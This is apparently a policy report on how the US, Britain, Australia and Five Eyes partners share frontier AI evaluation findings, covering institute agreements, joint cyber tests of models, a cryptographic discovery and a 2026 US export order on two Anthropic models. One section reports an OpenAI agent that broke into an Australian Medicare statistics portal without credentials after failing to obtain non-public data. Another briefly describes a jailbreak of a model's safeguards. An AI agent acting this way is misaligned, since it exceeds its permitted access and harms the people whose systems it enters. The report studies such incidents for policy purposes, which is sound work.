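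Canada has its own exemption for unclassified items and faster licensing, but the State Department refused requests to include it in the AUKUS arrangement because the law did not allow this. The department also rejected a general licence that would have let AUKUS partners pass unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes countries in support of AUKUS. New Zealand has neither Canada's exemption nor the AUKUS one. TTCP's five members therefore do not have equal access to American military technology, even when they work on the same research.

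Britain and the United States have had a separate defence AI and autonomy partnership since September 2026, almost six years after their military laboratories first agreed to share AI. Companies could use section 126.7 for this work if they met its conditions, because a transfer does not have to support AUKUS to qualify. Australia is not a member, so the two countries would have to decide separately whether to give it the results.

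## Agreements and joint tests among civil AI institutes

Outside defence, governments share evaluation work mainly through their civil AI institutes. The published parts of the institutes' agreements are much shorter than TTCP's rules and leave open most questions about who may receive a finding. But the institutes have put the agreements to use quickly. Britain and the United States signed theirs in April 2024, and by October both had tested the same unreleased model.

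### The memorandum between Britain and the United States

According to the US Department of Commerce, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed the memorandum for their governments. The full text does not appear to be public. The best record of its terms is the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

According to the summary, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including their methods and infrastructure. They would run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, work together on safety research and explore exchanging staff. They would also share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws and contracts.

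The reference to contracts means that an institute cannot use the memorandum to escape a promise of confidentiality to a company. The summary has no other term on confidentiality. It also has no rule on what a recipient may do with a finding or whether it may pass the finding to a third country, both of which TTCP settles in advance. The unpublished text may cover these points.

It is also unclear whether the memorandum covers access to models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts, describes it as an agreement to "share model access", but the official summary contains no such commitment. The summary uses "intend" throughout for what the institutes will do, which is the usual wording for an agreement that is not legally binding.

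A second agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, followed on 18 September 2025. It also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing, and the White House has published the full text as a *Memorandum of Understanding*. Under the deal, CAISI and UK AISI are to work towards best practices for measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The text does not mention sharing test results or access to models. The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either government can end it by written notice. It takes effect only alongside progress on a wider economic agreement, so a trade dispute could harm this part of the institutes' cooperation.

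According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. It does not alter existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum probably still applies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that UK AISI had an agreement with CAISI. She did not specify which agreement she meant.

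### A request to keep new models from British testers

These agreements did not protect British access to American models. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

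Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

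Even a short interruption can defeat the purpose of testing before release. Kelly reports that the request covered models the two companies launched on 22 September. The models had been out for 19 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. A British law might not have settled the September dispute, though, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

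### The memorandum between Britain and Australia

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Their governments issued an overview and press releases but do not appear to have published the full text. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, exchange best practices for testing, and conduct joint research on how to measure and manage risks.

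The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings and track how frontier models could help attackers and defenders in cyber security. It describes staff exchanges only as a possibility. The published accounts do not cover confidentiality or access to models, or make clear whether the memorandum is binding. If Australia asked for a British finding on an unreleased American model, the answer would probably depend on UK AISI's contract with the model's developer.

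Australia was still setting up its institute when the ministers signed, so most of the expertise will presumably come from Britain at first. The Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* says the new institute's job includes testing models itself, which should eventually give it findings to offer in return.

UK AISI has made similar arrangements with other countries. It announced a partnership with Canada's institute in 2024 and has an agreement with Singapore's. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security in June 2026.

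### Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes shared findings before they ran any joint tests. In 2024 UK AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the results to its American counterpart, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*.

The first joint evaluation by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes went further than the published terms of their memorandum, which committed them only to testing a publicly accessible model. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks later. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards.

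The institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests, so the work was less joint than its name suggests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes published only American results for biology, so any British ones stayed private. The institutes were more open about their methods. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the instructions for the AI model that graded answers in the American safeguard tests, and other evaluators could reuse those instructions.

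In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI published a second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1. They again ran separate tests during a limited period before release, this time on cyber, biology, and software and AI development. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release so the company could act on them.

UK AISI's list of posts shows no other joint evaluation with its American counterpart until July 2026. In the meantime, UK AISI published several evaluations of its own, including of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two institutes may have continued to share results privately.

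In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other US agencies. CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint evaluation in July 2026, so the order either allowed exceptions or did not last.

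### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights available for download by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due.

The evaluation used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each weakness into a working attack, and the test records how far it gets. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

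| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not stated in the text | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

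Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their main safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions of those models had the safeguards on, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary user could get from each model.

The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. They explained these limits along with the scores, but published no transcripts or attack code.

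The two institutes had fewer reasons for secrecy than they would have with an unreleased American model. Kimi K3 was already public, and anyone would soon be able to download and test it. The US government also had little to lose by publishing a finding that put American models well ahead. The test is good evidence that the two institutes can work together quickly, but it does not show that they would share an awkward finding about an American model as readily.

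### The International Network and its change of focus

The International Network is much broader than these bilateral arrangements, with members as different as Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Since dropping "safety institutes" from its name, it has concentrated on the science of measuring AI. UK AISI coordinates the network for 2026.

The members have agreed more readily on how to test than on what to disclose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions at a 2025 meeting in San Diego. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They left open what information evaluators should share or withhold.

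Canada's institute later proposed an answer to one of the open questions, and the Singaporean and French institutes wrote about two others. They did so as individual members, and the Network has not adopted Canada's proposal as a common rule. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network planned after its July 2026 meeting in Seoul to work next on best practices for testing agents.

### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

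The Network ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third, its largest at the time, in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

One part of the exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The participants tested two models as agents and used two others as judges to grade what the agents did. They used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, and ran the tests in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools. Six countries translated the material into their own languages and had people check the judges' decisions, which no single institute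 could easily have done.

In English, the agents passed about 40% of the safety tests. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Some pass rates had reached 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation, but it used different models and topics. Overall, the agents were slightly safer in English than in the other languages, but not for every model or type of risk.

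The AI judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. Two governments could reach quite different conclusions about the same agent's behaviour if one used an AI judge and the other used human graders.

UK AISI led the other part, which covered cyber attacks. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. All three started with the same settings, which allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed particular settings to see which affected the score, while staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU examined the transcripts.

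#### How much the methods mattered

The earlier exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The cyber results were more mixed. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model less accurate but barely affected the other. Changing a single tool or instruction made little difference to the overall success rate.

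Software bugs in the test environment may have mattered more. The models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the bugs may have made them look less capable.

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The participants warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and less than a year later, in a different test, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A shared method therefore needs regular updates, because a limit that suits one generation of models can lead testers to badly underestimate the next.

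#### Why the exercise concentrated on methods

According to UK AISI's account, agent testing was still too new for the results to show much about what models could do. The participants wanted to find problems in the tests first. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) likewise describes the aim as improving testing rather than ranking models. The published results identify the models only by letters, so readers could not use them to choose or avoid a particular product.

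This focus probably had practical advantages too. The cyber tasks were public and the models were open-source, so the institutes didn't need any company's permission and didn't reveal secret weapons knowledge. A joint test of whether unreleased models could help make biological weapons would have required every participant to protect the questions and answers to the same standard.

Members also had very different resources. Australia, which had no institute yet, took part with help from researchers at universities, a national science agency and private firms. Under TTCP, such outside researchers would have needed approval before seeing any shared information. The Network could include them easily because little of the material was sensitive.

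The price is that the exercise showed members how to run a more reliable cyber test, but not which current models were dangerous.

### A proposal for what the institutes should share

Thurnherr sorts information that would be useful to share into the three groups described earlier by asking whether it contains a company's private information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Thurnherr would share the information by default if both answers are no, withhold it for now if either is yes, and decide case by case if the answers are unclear.

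The main argument for sharing is that it would help the two countries themselves. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move somewhere with weaker rules. Other institutes can also take on some of the research.

Besides leaks and a loss of companies' trust, the paper mentions less obvious drawbacks. Preparing information for others takes staff time, and a research plan is harder to change once partners have adopted it. If everyone relies on the same methods, nobody may notice their flaws.

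| Information | Thurnherr's proposal for the Network | What institutes have done |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards and testing software | Share by default | Published common guidance and free software |
| Definitions of AI incidents, and lessons on running an institute | Share by default | UK AISI has published its engineering playbook |
| Detailed test methods | Decide case by case | Shared methods based on public tasks |
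| Results for released models | Decide case by case | Published some, including the three joint UK–US evaluations |
| Results for unreleased models | Withhold for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | UK AISI gave the US institute its results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Access to unreleased models | Withhold for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Companies gave both institutes access, until the US government asked them to delay Britain's |
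| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | No public example of sharing through the Network |

Events have supported the advice on what to share by default. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Its release does not seem to have damaged relations with companies. The institutes have also been as cautious with unreleased models as Thurnherr recommended.

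The proposal fits less well where Britain and the United States have different interests. Thurnherr treats them as a pair, since both have frontier AI companies and early access to models, and considers what they should give everyone else. In September 2026 the US government treated Britain as one of the partners who could wait. The companies had let UK AISI test models for years, so the immediate obstacle was the US government's wish to go first, rather than companies' fear of leaks. Thurnherr foresaw that the two institutes might lose their information advantage, but not that one government might deprive the other of it.

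Institutes have less reason to withhold findings about open-weight models. With Kimi K3, they had no confidential access to lose. Their report did reveal to potential attackers that the model's safeguards would not stop them, but anyone who tried the model could have discovered this.

The Kimi K3 test also gives some support to Thurnherr's worry about relying on the same methods. In 2024 the institutes ran separate tests and could compare them, but in 2026 they published a single set of results under both names. This avoids duplicate work and conflicting scores, but a flaw in the simulated network could mislead both governments at once.

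Thurnherr does not work out how trusted allies should share the most sensitive findings, and the published memoranda do not cover this either. In the March 2026 answer, Lloyd said that UK AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on AI capabilities that affect their national security. The government has not published the terms of that work.

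## Frontier AI in the Five Eyes security channels

The most sensitive AI findings would probably pass between security agencies rather than civil institutes. The Five Eyes agencies have secure networks, cleared staff and long experience of exchanging secrets. But apart from Britain's briefing on the encryption flaws, the public evidence that they exchange findings on frontier AI is mainly joint warnings and ministerial commitments. These show that the five governments agree about the risks, but not that they have exchanged test results.

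### What the US government holds

CAISI's first agreements to test companies' models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and other research. According to NIST, one purpose is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

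Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the US government that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so an agency with secret knowledge of a weapon could help write the questions and judge the answers, which a civil institute could not do alone.

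This should make the findings better, but also harder to share. Suppose a nuclear specialist from the Department of Energy supplies secret questions for a CAISI test of an unreleased model, and someone from the NSA finds a way round the model's safeguards during the same test. Before giving Britain the full report, CAISI might need consent from the Energy Department for the questions, from the NSA for the safeguard attack, and from the company for details of its model. A short conclusion that left out these details would be much easier to share.

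The June 2026 executive order gives the US government another source of findings through classified cyber tests and voluntary early access to models. Because the tests are classified, the government would probably have to approve the release of their findings before an ally could see them. Companies can also report what they find in their own tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography.

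The US government therefore probably holds far more findings on unreleased frontier models than any of its allies. Through TRAINS, a CAISI finding could reach security agencies that work with foreign partners every day. There appears to be no public account of this, and NIST's announcement of the company agreements does not mention allied governments.

### The joint warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, ten days after a US order cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, the five countries' cyber agencies issued a joint statement on frontier AI. The agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* quotes the statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The American signatories included David Imbordino, who leads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, and Nick Andersen, acting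 director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

The agencies warned business leaders that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*. They advised companies to install fixes faster, replace unsupported systems, and disconnect anything that does not need to be online.

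The statement is good evidence that the agencies share a judgment, but they could have reached it without seeing each other's test results. UK AISI had already published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, and many outside experts had been giving similar warnings for a year. CyberScoop notes that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources and that their advice has changed little in decades.

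The Five Eyes cyber agencies may have exchanged test results privately even though the statement included none. Company boards had little use for scores and test conditions, and intelligence agencies rarely publish secret evidence. A month after the statement, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3, with scores, methods and limitations. The Five Eyes cyber agencies do not appear to have published anything comparable.

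### What ministers promised in August

The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a short section on AI and national security. The commitments vary in strength:

| Subject | What the ministers agreed or did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
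| Access to models | "Committed" to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" | Who gets access, how soon, and whether it comes before release |
| Models that need scrutiny | "Discussed" the characteristics of a model that "may require additional government scrutiny" | Which characteristics, and whether the five countries will adopt a common list |
| Crisis planning | "Shared lessons" from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis | What the lessons were |
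| Test results | Nothing | Whether the countries exchange them at all |

The promised access is meant to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security", so the ministers may have been thinking mainly of organisations that want to use a model to find flaws in their own networks. Government testers, by contrast, would want the model before its release, and perhaps a version without its usual safeguards.

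A common list of warning signs could be valuable even if governments never exchanged test results. If all five agreed, for example, that a model needs scrutiny once it can attack a company network unaided, each could prepare when one of them announced that a model could do this. But the ministers only discussed the subject. On terrorism, they agreed to "joint assessment on emerging threats", so they could have used similar words about AI models if they had agreed to assess them together.

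These ministers also do not run CAISI or UK AISI. Less than a month after they met, the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI became public. The request suggests that the ministers' promise gave Britain little protection. The promise had no deadline and did not specify who would get access, so the request did not clearly break it.

### The cryptographic discovery of December 2026

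Encryption protects banking, web traffic and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A weakness in the mathematics can make these problems easier to solve than the designers assumed. Governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have not published the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone else.

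On 30 November Anthropic published different research, a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods. It had already shown the research to the US government and outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The official warning about cryptography in use came two days after publication, and it was not clear at first whether the warning was connected to the research.

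That warning came on 2 December from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. They said AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, but did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods faster, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could decrypt it.

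Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the US partner that had briefed the NCSC through classified channels as the NSA. Martin reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

The companies identified themselves on 5 December. They had restricted access to the findings, they explained, and would not publish their methods. By then several groups had received different parts of the discovery:

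| Recipient | What is publicly confirmed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The companies reported the weaknesses and helped officials assess the threat | Whether the companies also handed over their methods or gave access to the models |
| Britain's NCSC | The NSA briefed it, and it could confirm that the discovery was new and valid | When the briefing took place and how much mathematical detail it contained |
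| Cloudflare, a US internet company | Its chief executive said the company had been "briefed on something" | Who briefed it and in how much detail |
| Australia, Canada and New Zealand | No briefing by the US government appears to have been confirmed | Whether any of them received one in secret |
| The public | The weaknesses exist, and do not affect the US post-quantum standards | The algorithms, the severity of the weaknesses, the methods and the discovery dates |

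#### What Britain learned

Whitehouse's confidence that the discovery was valid could have come from the NCSC's own check of the mathematics, which would have required the technical details. It could also have come from trust in the NSA's check, for which a summary and the NSA's assurance might have been enough. He declined to identify the algorithms, which suggests that he knew which ones they were.

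There were also two findings to share: the weakness itself, and the fact that an unreleased AI model could help discover it. The second is closer to an evaluation finding in the usual sense, but the NCSC has confirmed only the first. It is therefore unknown whether Britain learned which models were involved, how much human help they needed, or how often they succeeded. Britain would need such details to judge how soon another model, including one from a hostile country, might find the same flaw.

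The episode is still the best public evidence that the Five Eyes security channels can carry a sensitive result from frontier AI testing. The NCSC publicly supported the American warning within a day, and the prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). But the briefing's date is secret, so the public cannot tell from this case how quickly the channel worked.

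The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030. The NSA's more urgent advice was for America's most sensitive networks, while the British timetable covers organisations more generally. Allies can therefore give different advice based on the same finding.

#### Other allies and the cost of secrecy

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies joined American and British ones in calling for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals and cyber agency, said recent developments "reinforce the need" to accelerate preparations and told organisations to have a detailed plan by the end of 2026. In its statement, quoted at length in Information Age's *'Do not ignore this': AI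 giants issue encryption warning* (2026), ASD described frontier AI as a growing risk but did not mention a US briefing or an independent confirmation of the discovery.

ASD could have written this advice from the public American announcement alone. It could equally have received a secret briefing that the NSA did not allow it to mention, since originator control can cover even the existence of a finding. For Canada and New Zealand, too, the lack of any public mention of a briefing is weak evidence of whether one took place.

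Cloudflare's case shows that private companies can receive information that some allied governments may not have. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company could not yet share all the details. *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (YAC News, 2026) reports that he distinguished the briefing from Anthropic's published research. Briefing Cloudflare made practical sense because it encrypts a large amount of web traffic and can protect many users by changing its own systems.

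The limited disclosure also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes growing speculation that whole families of encryption had failed, or that banks would be exposed within days. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several algorithms it had not approved for government use, without saying whether the discovery affected those algorithms, so readers could easily mistake a general clean-up for a list of broken algorithms. An ally that had heard only the public warning would have faced the same uncertainty when deciding which systems to replace first.

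### The Medicare breach that Canberra learned about late

The cryptographic discovery could reach Britain because two companies had reported it to the US government. A breach of an Australian government system earlier in 2026 went very differently. An OpenAI agent, running inside the company without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

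The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information.

Emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence:

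| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who is known to have learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public | Nobody new, because staff do not notice the email |
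| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | Services Australia's cyber security team |
| 14 September | The team begins to check the report | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw in the portal | No wider group recorded |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
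| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | The public |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company first had a record of it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

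The five countries' cyber agencies issued their joint warning on AI three days after the breach. When the countries' security ministers met in Sydney in August, OpenAI had had a record of the incident for about two weeks, but the Australian hosts had not heard about it.

No public evidence suggests that any US agency knew of the breach before the Australian government did. If none did, even a perfect arrangement between the five governments would have made no difference, because none of them had the information to share. If an American agency had known, it could have contacted ASD directly, and Australia might have started investigating weeks earlier.

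CAISI's agreements might not have revealed the breach either. As NIST describes them, they let government evaluators test a company's models and do research with the company. They do not clearly give the government access to records of everything the company's agents do during its own work, and OpenAI found the breach only by searching such records afterwards.

Part of the delay was in Australia. Services Australia took more than a day to notice the email, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A message from an ally would probably have gone to a cleared official instead of a public inbox, but that official would still have had to know which agency ran the portal. The breach led the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. If the new law required companies to report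 such incidents, Australia would depend less on when a company chose to send an email, and would have reports to pass on to its allies.

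## The June 2026 US order cutting off foreign access to two models

A week before the Medicare breach, allied governments lost access to two frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but some allies waited much longer for Mythos 5.

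### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had launched the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix flaws in their systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's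 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

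| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US institutions, with some foreign bodies added later |

The approved group had more than 100 members, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". All appear to have been American, but the annex does not seem to be public.

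### The government's reason and the company's reply

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary. Administration officials later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

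After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic checked whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more requests that are harmless. The company said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

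The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in making the problem look small. But its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. If the claim is right, the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A worse jailbreak could still exist, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

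### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers, and they often precede public restrictions.

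The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

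The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States already counts as a "deemed export", but someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. Their request goes to computers controlled by Anthropic or a cloud company, which run the model and send back only the answer. In his letter, Lutnick treated this remote access as a release of the technology itself.

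Mayer Brown raises several objections:

- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. That advice is still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify the item.
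- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. The department had never used it to require licences for the whole world.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. Its stronger objections are about whether the law allowed the department to respond this way.

Four members of Congress, from both parties, also questioned the process. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether rival models had the same abilities, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order.

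An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. No court appears to have ruled on the legal objections, so this or a future administration could try the same method again.

### What allies lost

The Commerce Department exempted no ally. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban explicitly covered citizens of allied nations. The AUKUS exemption did not help Britain or Australia because it covers only military exports. Anthropic could have applied for a licence to supply a particular ally, but there is no public record that it did.

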